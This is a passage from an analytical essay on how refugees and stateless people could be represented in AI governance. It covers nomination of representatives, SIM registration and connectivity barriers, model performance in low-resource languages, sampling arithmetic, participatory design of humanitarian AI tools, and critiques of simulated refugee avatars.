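| Internally displaced people | 68.7 million | 4.4 | 3 |
| Refugees and asylum-seekers | 50.6 million | 3.3 | 3 |
| Stateless people | 4.5 million | 0.3 | 2 |

The shares are approximate because some people appear in two rows. Even if there are 15 million stateless people, their proportional share would be slightly less than one seat. The last column gives them two, one for those who never moved and one for those who are also displaced, because the two groups' needs differ so much. Most of the added representation comes from the share of internally displaced people, who might reasonably complain.

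**Choosing who nominates.** This is the hardest step. About nine in ten of the people who are both stateless and displaced are Rohingya, so the second stateless seat would in practice be theirs, at least at first. Several people might be able to nominate for it, and each choice has a serious drawback:

- UNHCR knows the camps, but it would be choosing people to comment on its own AI systems, among other things.
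- Registered refugee-led organizations are easy to check, but in Bangladesh none can register.
- The winners of the camp vote of 2025 have some authority, but very few camp residents could take part in choosing them.
- Rohingya groups abroad can speak freely, but people in the camps cannot replace their leaders.
- A draw by lot would be hard for any faction to control, but it needs a list of names, and the Rohingya know what can happen to those.

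Under the Permanent Forum's formula, the official who makes the appointment would face the problem instead, and might receive four names from four rival councils. The official would consult governments before choosing, so states would influence both halves of the group. Bangladesh would probably prefer one of the names, and whoever held Myanmar's seat might object to all of them or to the word "Rohingya".

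It would be better to keep governments out of the second half. Any group of, say, 50 displaced or stateless people could nominate a candidate and name one person to a selection pool, even if the group was not registered. Organizers would draw a panel from the pool by lot, and the panel would choose the members after hearing objections in confidence. Rival groups could all take part without first having to win recognition.

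Unless somebody checks that the 50 people exist, one well-financed faction could invent a hundred groups. But the checker would hold a list of politically active refugees, which an armed group or a government might want. UNHCR is the obvious candidate in Bangladesh, but the Rohingya have reason to hesitate before giving it their names again. A local organization that refugees trust could check the signatures and then destroy them, though this would make a later audit nearly impossible. That seems acceptable for the first three-year term, with members serving only once until the method has been tested.

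### A people or a condition

A more basic objection to borrowing from these precedents is that most of them represent a people with a shared identity or claim. Tibetans disagree about a great deal, but they share a language, a history and a wish to decide Tibet's future. Displaced people have all lost a state's protection in some way, but a Sudanese farmer in a camp in Darfur, a Venezuelan nurse in Bogotá and a Rohingya teacher may agree on nothing. Unlike the Inuit, most displaced people also hope to leave the group as soon as they can. Even the League's refugee bodies sorted people by origin, as Russians or Armenians, rather than treating refugees as one constituency.

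International bodies already give seats to people who share a condition rather than a culture or a homeland. Workers have had delegates at the International Labour Organization since 1919. The board of the Global Fund, which pays for the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a voting seat for communities affected by those diseases, although their members would rather not belong to that group. The category "Indigenous" covers thousands of peoples. Maasai and Saami herders have in common mainly how states have treated them, but their peoples built a shared politics through decades of meetings.

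I find the reply mostly convincing about whether there is something to represent.

 

The International Labour Organization's example is less helpful for deciding who should represent refugees. Its workers' delegates come from unions with paying members, and governments must choose them in agreement with the most representative unions. Refugees have few organizations of that kind.

The comparison with workers also suggests limiting the issues the seat covers. A workers' delegate speaks for workers on wages and safety, but isn't expected to speak for them on religion. Members of the AI group could likewise speak only on problems that arise from lacking a state's protection, such as how models handle asylum claims, missing papers and disputed nationality. They could ask for a general rule on what a model should do when a government refuses to recognize a people's name. The Rohingya teacher's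 complaint about how chatbots tell her people's history would go to Rohingya organizations instead, despite the rivalries among them.

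## Phones, identity papers and languages as conditions of taking part

Very few displaced people will sit on a body that makes decisions about AI, so most are most likely to be heard through online surveys and consultations. To respond, they need a device, a phone signal, a working SIM card, money for data, and questions in a language that both they and the system can handle. The same conditions affect whether their writing reaches the public web, where AI companies collect much of their training text.

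### Coverage, phones and the price of data

Most people who are offline live within reach of a signal. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 97 per cent of the world's population has at least 3G coverage in 2026 but only 76 per cent use the internet, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device. It put that share at 58 per cent for 2024, with another 3.1 billion people living under coverage they did not use (GSMA, 2025). The GSMA's measure is probably the better guide for a survey on a sensitive subject, because people on borrowed phones may not be able to answer in private.

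In low-income countries, only 32 per cent of people use the internet, and 57 per cent of those aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind. These figures should not be applied to all refugees, because many live in middle-income countries such as Colombia and Turkey, where phones are common. UNHCR's annual statistics have in recent years put the share of refugees living in the least developed countries at about a quarter, although ITU states that most live there. Refugees are also often poorer than their neighbours, so a national average will tend to overstate their access to phones and the internet.

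Mobile data also takes up the largest share of income in the poorest countries. InfoCom's *ITU* (2026) reports that a basic monthly package costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the median country but 6.1 per cent in the median least developed country. The share is much higher for a refugee who is legally barred from working. A short text questionnaire uses very little data, but a two-hour video discussion could use up a week's allowance.

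Refugee women are more likely than men to be left out of online consultations. In Uganda, about 25 per cent of refugee women use the internet, compared with 50 per cent of refugee men, according to Biometric Update's *Digital inclusion for refugee women must go beyond connectivity*, which summarizes GSMA research. An online poll of refugees there could easily reach two men for every woman. In South Sudan, refugee women rely on shared or borrowed devices more than men do, and male relatives often control a household's shared phone. A woman who disagrees with her husband about what a chatbot should tell girls about marriage may not want to type her answer on a phone he controls.

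### SIM registration in Uganda, Kenya and Bangladesh

In most countries, a mobile operator must check a customer's identity before activating a SIM card. The shop records the number of an official document, often with a photograph or fingerprints, and the operator may check these against a government database. Registration links the phone number to a named person. Refugees without an accepted document have to go without a SIM card or use one that somebody else has registered.

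| | Uganda | Kenya | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a refugee needs | A refugee identity card or a family attestation letter | Normally, the government's refugee identity card | A UNHCR registration number, under a scheme that began in November 2025 |
| Who is left out | People who have not registered | Asylum-seekers and others still waiting for a card | Everyone under 18, and most adults so far |
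| Main remaining obstacle | The cost of phones and data | Delays in getting the card | The government's permission |

Uganda has accepted attestation letters for SIM registration since 2019, so a registered family does not have to wait for individual cards. But as the figures for women show, a legal SIM is not enough if people cannot afford a phone. Kenya's rule works well for a refugee who has her card, but one who is still waiting for hers may have to ask a Kenyan to register a SIM for her.

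Refugee women in Ethiopia are twice as likely as men to have a SIM registered in the name of a friend or relative, according to GSMA's *Closing the digital divide for refugee women means understanding their full experience*. The registered owner can block the number or claim it back. Many websites confirm an account by texting a code, so whoever controls the number may also control the account a refugee uses to answer a survey.

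Refugee cards do not help stateless people who have never moved. Kenya's Pemba community lived on the coast for generations without national identity cards, and they could not claim refugee cards because they had not fled from anywhere. The government recognized them as citizens in 2023.

### Legal SIM cards for the Rohingya

Until November 2025, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh could not legally own a SIM card, but many had one anyway. The Daily Star's *Rohingyas use 3 lakh mobiles* reports that a committee of the telecom regulator found about 300,000 local connections in use in the camps. The regulator then asked operators which national identity cards people had used to get them, a concern for any Bangladeshi who had let someone else use theirs.

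On 10 November 2025, officials handed the first 100 legal SIM cards to Rohingya community leaders. Prothom Alo's *10,000 Rohingyas to receive SIM cards, 100 get them on first day* (2025) describes the plan:

- Adults register with the number from their UNHCR record, because they have no national identity card.
- The first phase covers 10,000 people, at a rate of at least 500 a day.
- The four mobile operators give Rohingya users a separate series of phone numbers.
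- The authorities block the unofficial SIM cards.

Progress since then is hard to measure because UNHCR wrote only that the pilot had begun in Camp 4 by the end of 2025. Ten thousand cards would reach fewer than one in 100 of the 1.19 million Rohingya in Bangladesh. The camps probably hold somewhat more than half a million adults, so giving each of them a card would take about three years at 500 a day.

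If officials block the unofficial SIM cards before most people have legal ones, fewer Rohingya will be online than before the reform. Recent arrivals might wait longest, because their biometric enrolment gives the family an assistance card but no individual identity document (UNHCR, 2025). It is unclear whether operators accept the record behind that card. There were nearly 147,000 of these recent arrivals by March 2026.

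The first legal SIM cards went to the president and executive members of the United Council of Rohang, the body that emerged from the disputed camp vote of 2025. One of the Council's organizers told The Financial Express (*Bangladesh distributes SIM cards in Rohingya camps to curb 'illegal use'*) that people had often been cheated when buying illegal cards, and that approved ones would be safer. He is probably right about the cheating. But a company that recruited by phone on the first day and required legal numbers would have reached only community leaders.

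A refugee who has a SIM card may still be unable to collect a survey payment. Many survey firms pay through mobile money, and according to a UNHCR legal survey, refugees in Bangladesh could not open mobile money accounts. UNHCR and the government have agreed to test mobile financial services in 2026, starting with refugees who volunteer in the camps. Until those services reach more people, an organizer may have to pay in phone credit or goods.

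### Traceable phones and shutdowns

Officials presented the SIM cards partly as a security measure. The refugee commissioner said they would help the authorities monitor the camps and reduce drug trafficking and terrorism. Both are real problems, and refugees are the main victims of the armed groups. But a phone number tied to a name also makes it easier to find someone who criticizes the government or one of those groups.

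When the scheme began, the government had not explained how it would store or monitor the registration data, according to Rohingya Khobor's *Bangladesh starts giving legal SIM cards to Rohingya community*. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* says that the telecom regulator, the home ministry, the Election Commission and other bodies will be able to see refugees' basic details, photographs and fingerprints through a new government database. UNHCR lists legal SIM cards as a benefit of this arrangement, but warns that refugees who refuse to let the authorities process their data may be deregistered and lose assistance.

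UNHCR says that the new system shares no new types of data, and that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. Refugees may not find this promise reassuring after the earlier transfer of registration records. They also have a poor choice, because a person who gives up the phone to protect her privacy risks losing her food card.

An organizer can reduce the danger but not remove it. If the Rohingya teacher answers a survey on an encrypted website, her mobile operator can see which site she visited and when, but not what she wrote. If she answers by ordinary text message, the operator can read her replies. But text messages reach people who have only a basic phone, so a survey for refugees could use them for harmless questions and ask disputed ones, such as how a model should describe an armed group, on the encrypted site or in a private interview.

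Even a registered phone cannot get online during an internet shutdown. Inquirer Technology's *Bangladesh bans cellphone services in Rohingya camps* reported that in 2019 Bangladesh told operators to suspend data services in the camps from 5 p.m. to 5 a.m. Full mobile internet did not return until August 2020. A separate number series for Rohingya users could make this easier to repeat, since operators could cut them off without affecting Bangladeshis nearby. Access Now, a digital rights organization, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including 85 in Myanmar.

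A lost internet connection is particularly likely to exclude people when a consultation has a fixed closing date. The UN's portal for the AI Dialogue closed on 30 April 2026. If a camp had lost its connection that week, the list of submissions would not have shown that anyone was missing. Organizers could accept late answers from places with a known shutdown with almost no extra effort.

### The Connectivity for Refugees initiative

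The main international effort to get refugees online is Connectivity for Refugees, which UNHCR, ITU, the GSMA and Luxembourg launched at the 2023 Global Refugee Forum. It works on coverage, prices, digital skills and the rules that keep refugees from registering SIM cards. It aims to connect 20 million people by 2030, counting both refugees and people in the communities that host them.

In March 2026, UNHCR (2026) projected that the initiative would have reached over one million people in more than 15 countries by the middle of the year. If so, the partners would have covered about 5 per cent of the target in two and a half years and would need to work many times faster to reach the rest. The target looks unlikely at the current pace, but it is still possible because new networks can serve many people at once after a slow start.

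The partners are seeking $20 million for core support and $200 million for direct investment, according to Ecofin Agency's *UNHCR, ITU Expand Connectivity for Refugees Initiative* (2025). Together, these sums come to $11 for each person in the target, much less than the price of a smartphone, so most people would have to supply their own device or share one. At the Farchana settlement in Chad, Sudanese refugees use a shared computer centre. Such a centre would be a good place for a consultation because staff could help people who have never filled in a form online, though participants might worry about who could see their screens.

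The initiative has so far treated AI as a side issue at most. On 8 July 2026, the day after the AI Dialogue ended, its partners held a session in Geneva on connecting refugees. The programme in ITU's *High-Level Dialogue* (2026) lists "participation in society" among the benefits of being online, but its stated aims concern networks, regulation and money.

### Languages the models handle badly

A refugee who gets online still has to understand the questions. Rohingya is mainly a spoken language, with several competing writing systems. Unicode, the standard that lets computers display text, only added the language's own Hanifi script in 2018. In a 2017 assessment by Internews, a media development organization, 73 per cent of Rohingya refugees described themselves as illiterate in every language. The share has probably fallen as children have gone to school, but a written questionnaire would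 still exclude many adults. The teacher could answer one in Burmese, but many of her pupils' parents could not.

Languages with little written text also provide little training data. Models presumably learn about the Rohingya mostly from what journalists, aid agencies and governments have written about them in English, Bengali and Burmese. Voice messages between refugees don't appear on the public web, which protects their privacy but limits what models can learn of their language. In Tigray, where people speak Tigrinya, a communications blackout kept most people offline for much of the war of 2020 to 2022, when they had a great deal to record.

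Published tests cover languages very unevenly:

| Language | Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | Questions about news articles (Gaim and colleagues, 2023) | The best model scored 76 per cent, and people about 92 | These were small models, older than today's chatbots |
| Yoruba and Arabic | OpenAI's exam questions for GPT-5 (2025) | About 81 per cent in Yoruba, and 90 in Arabic | The 14 languages include neither Tigrinya, Dari nor Rohingya |
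| Burmese | *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a set of tests for language models | Covers the official language of Myanmar | Many Rohingya do not speak Burmese |

The Tigrinya score measures how much the model's answers overlap with correct ones. Current models would very likely do better, because models have improved greatly in most languages since 2023. But the comparison between Yoruba and Arabic suggests that the gap between languages can persist in a strong model, even for a language with tens of millions of speakers like Yoruba. A high score in Burmese may not carry over to Rohingya, which belongs to a different language family and is much closer to the Chittagonian spoken around Cox's Bazar.

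Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, is so close to Iranian Persian that a model trained on Persian will handle much of it. But a test labelled "Persian" usually covers the Iranian variety, and Afghans may use different words for an official document or a relative. Small translation errors can matter. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an Afghan refugee, a Pashto speaker, had submitted a written asylum claim that contradicted her interview because a translation tool had changed "I" to "we". In a consultation, the same mistake would make one person's opinion look like her community's.

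CLEAR Global, a non-profit that includes the volunteer network Translators without Borders, works on languages that commercial systems neglect. In 2018 its translators reported that 36 per cent of the Rohingya refugees they tested could not understand a simple sentence in Chittagonian, although aid agencies had relied on Chittagonian speakers as interpreters. The translators also compiled a glossary of humanitarian terms in Rohingya and other local languages.

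In 2020 the organization's researchers also trained a Tigrinya-to-English translation system for humanitarian use. Training it first on related languages in the same script raised its score by 1.3 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain is modest, and the method requires a better-documented related language. Rohingya's closest relative, Chittagonian, has little written text.

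For now, a consultation in Rohingya needs human interpreters and recorded speech. Refugees appear comfortable talking in person. In the first quarter of 2026, complaint desks in the camps received 67 per cent of the 70,520 questions, requests and complaints in the shared feedback system, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026). UNHCR reads this as a clear preference for face-to-face contact, but it could equally show that many people have no phone they can safely use.

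### A random sample of 1,000 people

Suppose an AI company could remove all these obstacles and draw 1,000 people perfectly at random from the world's 8.2 billion. The expected number from any group is its share of the population multiplied by 1,000:

- 117.8 million displaced people give about 14;
- 41.6 million refugees give about 5;
- 4.5 million stateless people give about 0.5, or 1.2 if there are really ten million.

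If the company draws 1,000 people at random from a world population of 8.2 billion, and 4.5 million of those people are stateless, there is about a 58 per cent chance that the sample will include no stateless people. If ten million are stateless, the chance is still about 30 per cent.

The obstacles make these numbers much smaller. Nobody has measured the pass rates for displaced people as a whole, so the rates in this table are illustrative. Each rate applies only to the people who got past the obstacle in the row above.

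| Condition | Illustrative share who meet it | Displaced people left | Refugees left | Stateless people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of 1,000 | – | 14.4 | 5.1 | 0.55 |
| Network coverage | 90% | 12.9 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| A usable device | 60% | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| A working SIM card | 80% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| Money for data | 75% | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Able to read the questions | 70% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
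| A language on offer | 60% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

Each rate in the table is moderate, but together they exclude 86 per cent of the displaced people. The chance of hearing from no stateless person rises from 58 to 93 per cent. The true chance could be higher, because the table uses the same SIM card rate for stateless people as for everyone else.

The table shows how many remain of the 1,000 people the company first selected. If the company instead keeps recruiting until it has 1,000 completed answers, the loss of displaced people is smaller, because other people face obstacles too. If 60 per cent of everyone else gets through, the 1,000 answers would include about three displaced people instead of two.

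Better access alone would not solve the problem. Recorded questions would let people who cannot read take part, and more languages would let others do so, but such reforms could at most restore the 14 displaced people in the table's first row. That is too few to show what displaced people think, since the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 26 percentage points either way. The company would need a random sample of about 180,000 people to expect 100 stateless people in it.

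### Oversampling without a list

The usual remedy is oversampling, or recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would call for. With 100 stateless respondents, the margin of error falls to about 10 percentage points. If the company wants a result for the whole world, it has to weight those 100 people down until together they count for about half a person in 1,000. Oversampling therefore helps the company learn what stateless people want, but doesn't give them more influence on the overall average. They gain influence only if the company reports their answers separately and agrees to act on them.

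Oversampling normally starts from a list of the group's members. UNHCR often has one for refugees in a camp. Internally displaced people who rent rooms in a city may not be on any list, and many stateless people are missing from official records because they are stateless. Where no list exists, compiling one could put people in danger, since anyone who obtained it would learn where to find members of an unwanted minority.

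There are ways to manage with fewer names:

1. **UNHCR draws the sample.** It picks people from its own records and passes on the invitations, so the company never sees the list. Refugees would know, however, that the agency that registers them for aid had chosen them.
2. **Interviewers sample places.** They choose camp blocks at random from a map, then visit every twentieth shelter. This needs no names, but it needs the authorities' permission, and it works badly where displaced people live scattered among everyone else.
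3. **Participants recruit one another.** In respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, a few people each pass numbered coupons to others they know. Researchers give less weight to people with many contacts, who are more likely to receive a coupon. The method can reach stateless people who avoid officials, though it may miss those without friends in the group, and the coupon records show who knows whom.

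A survey firm could also dial random numbers in the new series that operators have set aside for the Rohingya, and so reach legal SIM users without knowing their names. Anyone else who learned the series could do the same, and would know before the call connected that the person answering was Rohingya.

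## Refugees in the design of humanitarian AI

Refugees usually answer surveys about an AI system after other people have decided what it is for. Participatory design involves affected people earlier, while the designers can still change the system. In humanitarian AI, refugees and other people in crises have mostly helped by supplying information and judging prototypes. They have seldom written a system's rules, and aid organizations have kept the power to stop it.

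### Five steps in designing a system

The table compares two projects across five steps in the design of an AI system. Signpost AI is a set of chatbots and assistants from the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large refugee aid organization. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, held its trial in Antakya, a Turkish city that earthquakes devastated in 2023.

| Step | What refugees could help decide | Signpost AI | Nesta's trial in Antakya |
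|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether they need a chatbot or more caseworkers | IRC staff decided | The Red Cross had already built the tool |
| Gathering data | Which sources to trust | Communities help produce local information | The tool uses satellite images |
| Setting rules | What the system should refuse to say | IRC staff wrote them | Residents ranked safety measures |
| Testing | Whether the results help | IRC staff checked the answers | Residents weighed benefits and risks |
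| Deciding whether to stop | Whether to switch the system off | IRC staff advise | Residents gave a recommendation, and aid organizations decide |

Two recent reviews differ on the stages at which people usually participate. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects and found participation mostly in defining the problem, evaluating the system and overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 projects and found it mostly in building datasets and in running and monitoring finished systems.

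The difference probably arises because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, while Kim and colleagues also counted people who labelled data. Mushkani's collection therefore shows what participation looks like when it goes fairly well.

### Signpost AI

Signpost began in 2015 as websites and social media channels where displaced people could find local information and write to staff. The International Rescue Committee says Signpost has since reached more than 20 million people. Personal replies helped people most, but staff could not write enough of them, so the organization turned to AI.

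In late 2024, the pilot covered El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy in 11 languages and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) gives a typical question from a Salvadoran woman who is crossing Mexico with her son and needs shelter and services for him. The chatbot responds with a list of providers near her.

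Signpost judges the chatbot's answers by four rules. They should:

- respond to distress in suitable language;
- address the person's main concern in simple words;
- keep information confidential and leave out personal opinions, stereotypes and political statements;
- admit what the chatbot cannot do, and avoid telling people what to do.

Signpost's account of how it wrote these rules mentions only staff. Its protection, product and software development teams drew the first three from existing guidance for human moderators. Signpost added the fourth after protection officers noticed chatbots giving users orders in an authoritative tone. The teams considered client satisfaction as a measure but did not make it one of the four.

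The rule against political statements is a small example of deciding what AI should value. If the Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar asked such a chatbot where her people come from, someone would have to decide whether "Myanmar" was a fact or a political statement. The rule against giving orders is easier to defend, because frightened people may obey a chatbot that is wrong. But some refugees might want a plain instruction when they have only minutes to act, and designers could ask them about this.

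In early pilots, about 75 per cent of the answers met the quality standard, so staff still had to check replies before sending them, but they became nearly 70 per cent more productive. The IRC has since built a platform with stricter safeguards and piloted assistants in eight countries. Some of these assistants deal with users directly. The IRC's account of them includes no comparable quality score.

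A refugee can refuse the chatbot by writing to a person instead, as long as the IRC employs enough people to reply, but refugees have no way to refuse the project as a group. Signpost's roadmap for 2025 assigned people within the organization, whom it calls "Quality decision-makers", to recommend whether bots should talk directly to clients.

### Nesta in Nepal, Cameroon and Turkey

Nesta's work shows that people without technical training can contribute to more of the steps. Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response* describes a year-long project in which Nesta, the Red Cross societies of Nepal and Cameroon, and other partners built two prototypes. One predicted which non-food relief goods different households in Nepal would need after a disaster. The other let Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon check COVID-19 rumours by text message and get advice on answering them.

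The World Economic Forum (2022) reports that communities helped build the datasets, set the criteria for judging the tools and refine the models. Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders* profiles several local specialists who did technical work, including Saurav Poudel, a data science teacher who worked on the model for distributing relief goods. Nesta concluded that participation can improve a model's performance and increase trust in it, but could not say which part of the process produced the trust. The participants were Red Cross volunteers and people in crisis-affected places, not refugees as such.

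The Antakya trial in November 2024 tested whether residents could judge a tool that others had made, Red Cross software that identifies damaged buildings from satellite images. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes two workshops in which 24 residents watched short animations, questioned experts, discussed the tool and voted. They considered risks such as the software underestimating damage, which could leave some areas with too little aid.

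Twenty-two of them (92 per cent) were positive about using the tool in future emergencies. They prioritised staff training and continuous monitoring of its effects over other safety measures. Nesta put their views and their final recommendation into a prototype "AI Safety Label", alongside the Red Cross's technical evaluation of its own tool.

A group of 24 people is too small to represent a city, and residents might view a tool that inspects buildings more favorably than one that assesses asylum claims. Nesta calls the group diverse but does not say whether it included any of the many Syrian refugees in the area. The trial is still good evidence against the claim that AI is too complicated for such discussions. One participant with only primary schooling said they could now explain AI to others.

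The residents could advise against the tool, but no aid organization had to follow their advice. Humanitarian workers told Nesta that their organizations would not sign up to such a label unless donors strongly endorsed it or large agencies went first. Agencies would therefore have to accept a community's refusal only if they had agreed to do so beforehand.

### Refugee expertise in testing

AI systems that refugees led in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find in public records, though there is plenty of guidance on co-design. CDAC Network's *Co-designing AI solutions with crisis-affected communities* explains how to involve people from the first design through to the system's governance, and UNHCR has promised co-design in its AI plans.

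The clearest recent example of such expertise in use is a small test of guardrails, the software that checks whether a chatbot's answers follow a policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes how it worked:

1. The researchers wrote 30 humanitarian scenarios in English and translated them into Farsi.
2. They put all 60 to three language models.
3. Three guardrails scored the answers against policies in both languages.
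4. One of the authors, a Farsi speaker with "lived and research experience in refugee and migration contexts", scored the answers separately.

The author's scores were the standard for judging the guardrails, so the author decided what counted as a safe answer for an asylum-seeker. But the author was also a researcher on the project, and nobody in a camp had chosen this person to set the standard.

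### How projects find participants

Researchers usually decide whom to involve. Kim and colleagues found that researchers most often started recruitment themselves, mainly through organizations. All five researchers they interviewed, four of whom had worked on humanitarian AI, relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers worked less well. One interviewee said much of recruitment came down to "vibes".

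Working through refugee-led organizations is sensible, since a trusted local group can explain the project and spot bad questions. This works poorly where refugees cannot register organizations, as in Bangladesh. A researcher there would probably have to work through an aid agency, and participants might reasonably assume that their answers affected their aid.

Designers can also easily leave out groups that are hard to involve. One interviewee regretted excluding some of the people affected by a system, but including them could have added years of ethics approvals and other formalities. Rules that protect vulnerable people in research can therefore keep them out of the design process.

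Three of the five said that tools they had built for non-profits were no longer in use. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the organization had changed how it collected data. Participants may still have gained money, contacts or knowledge, but those who gave their time to shape a tool lost that influence when it fell out of use.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten. In the guidance, the aim of participation was to shift power towards affected people, but in practice companies involved people mainly to serve customers better or to comply with rules. When a company sells software to an aid agency, the agency is the customer, so the company could meet its customer's needs without consulting any refugees.

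### Madianou's argument about technocolonialism

Mirca Madianou, a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London, doubts that better recruitment would be enough. In *Technocolonialism* (2019), and in a later book of the same name, she argues that digital technology in aid work renews colonial relationships of dependence. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. **An unequal start.** Donors and agencies based mostly in rich countries decide what help people receive, often in places those countries once ruled.
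2. **Data extraction.** Agencies collect fingerprints, family details and opinions from people who need aid, partly to satisfy donors' audits. The people who supply the data rarely control its later use.
3. **Experiments.** Agencies and companies try new technology on people who cannot easily decline, in places where regulation is weak and lawsuits are unlikely.
4. **The flow of value.** Companies gain experience, publicity and sometimes data. Donors get figures that show efficiency, and governments may reuse the records for security.
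5. **Deeper dependence.** Each system makes the next one easier to introduce, and none of this requires anyone to mean harm.

The Rohingya registration is strong evidence for the second step, because the refugees gave biometric data to get a card and Bangladesh then passed the data to Myanmar. Signpost offers some support for the third. When it announced its AI laboratory, Signpost said it would use its presence in 35 countries and its more than 750,000 clients a month to pilot promising tools. A caseworker would see this as a chance to help many people, but it also means testing products on people in need.

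The fourth step is harder to prove. The IRC says that Google's philanthropic arm, Anthropic and other supporters gave the aid project money, computing power or technical help. The companies may have gained goodwill and useful knowledge in return, but nobody has published a value for these, and the IRC does not say that the companies received refugees' data.

Vinck and Pham make a related argument in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, without relying on colonial history. They warn of "intelligence extraction", in which agencies turn people's experiences into models that are useful to the aid system, but give those people no say in what the models highlight or leave out. Vinck and Pham also work in the field they criticize, having co-founded KoboToolbox, a survey tool that aid agencies use and that now includes AI features.

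### Consent when people depend on aid

A refugee's consent to a trial means little unless she knows she is part of it, can get the same help another way, and can leave without losing anything. A ticked box on a form does not establish any of these conditions, as the dispute over the Rohingya registration showed.

These conditions are easier to meet for some systems than for others. A woman who ignores a chatbot's list of shelters loses little if a caseworker also answers her. But if an agency uses software to decide which households get food, she can't refuse it without going hungry. Vinck and Pham want some uses to require collective governance as well as individual consent, and others to be banned. Collective governance would help where one person's refusal achieves nothing, since a community could object to the whole system before an agency installed it. It would also raise the familiar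 problem of deciding who represents the people in the camp.

### Access, demand and the cost of doing nothing

Defenders of humanitarian AI first point to practical gains. In north-eastern Nigeria, the IRC's aprendIA chatbot helps teachers in crisis-affected areas with lessons and classroom management through messaging apps they already use. The number of teachers using it grew from about 400 to 4,700, and the IRC expected more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. These figures don't measure how much pupils learn, but a teacher without training or colleagues nearby may well be glad of the help.

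Many people want these tools. In Antakya, the residents compared the software with tired local responders, some of whom had just lived through the earthquake, rather than with a perfect assessment. An outsider who rejected the tool on the residents' behalf, out of concern about colonialism, would also be overruling them. But 92 per cent of the residents thought it important that humanitarians involve people like them in decisions about AI, which is close to what Madianou's readers would ask for.

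The third reply is that refusing a technology also has drawbacks. In *Does the United Nations need agents?* (2025), Albrecht, a researcher at United Nations University, asks what would happen without AI. During an epidemic or in a war zone, an agency might be unable to run a survey at all. Where it can, untrained interpreters may distort the answers, and people may tell an aid worker whatever seems likely to bring help.

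This comparison is fair, but it leaves out a third option, spending the same money on trained interpreters or phone calls. The replies about access and need address whether people should have the tools, while much of Madianou's objection is about who controls them. A refugee can want Signpost's chatbot and still want a vote on its rule about political statements.

### Amina, a simulated refugee

Albrecht made his argument about a much stranger tool than a chatbot. In 2025 his team created Amina, an AI character that plays a middle-aged Sudanese woman in the Metche camp in eastern Chad. Most refugees there are Masalit, an ethnic group from Darfur. The idea was that aid workers could question Amina when they could not reach real refugees. It worked in four steps:

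1. An AI agent collected dozens of surveys, reports and articles by or about the refugees, as well as folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums.
2. The agent sorted the material into a knowledge base.
3. When a user asked a question, the system retrieved the most relevant passages.
4. A language model turned them into an answer, which a video avatar spoke aloud.

The team tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys of refugees that were not in the knowledge base. Sixteen answers (80 per cent) matched the surveys. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent, even if the 20 were typical. The surveys might also have been in the language model's original training data. Because a single character gives one answer at a time, it can match the majority view in a camp while leaving out the views of the minority.

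The team also built Abdalla, a simulated commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of these refugees had fled. Albrecht reports that the two characters found "surprising points of agreement" on stability, education and the safety of women and children when they discussed what would improve life in the region. He suggests that such conversations could reveal common ground. They might give a mediator an idea to try, but no survivor had offered the compromise, so they are not evidence that a Masalit survivor would agree with a commander from that force.

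Humanitarian workers, mediators and other experts tried the characters at a workshop in May 2025. They said refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life" and feared that the avatars could reinforce bias or make suffering look milder than it is (Albrecht, 2025, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*). *Ask Amina* (Madad, 2025) was more sympathetic, and treated the demonstration as a deliberate provocation that could help people ask better questions before such tools became policy.

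Albrecht does not name the critics he quotes, so it is unclear whether any had been refugees, and published reactions from people in Metche are lacking. A 404 Media journalist who reported on the project in *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* talked with the avatar, which described fleeing with "my kids". Albrecht said the team was "just playing around with the concept", according to Ha (2025) in *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*. The avatar was an experiment, and UNHCR did not run it. Albrecht's paper recommended that refugee-led organizations from Darfur review and approve a character like Amina, but the public could already talk to this one online.

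### AI proxies in global governance

The bodies that discuss what AI should value could use the same idea. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, proposes using AI characters to represent people whom international organizations seldom hear. The characters could supply quick assessments in a crisis, help diplomats rehearse negotiations, and take part in simulated policy discussions. Albrecht says they should add to human participation and never replace it, and that communities should know about them and be able to opt out.

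Refugees can't easily opt out of an AI proxy that isn't based on any one person. A Masalit woman could ask the team to remove her forum posts, but the proxy, Amina, would still speak as a woman from her camp. If half the camp objected, the designers would still have to decide whether that was enough to switch it off.

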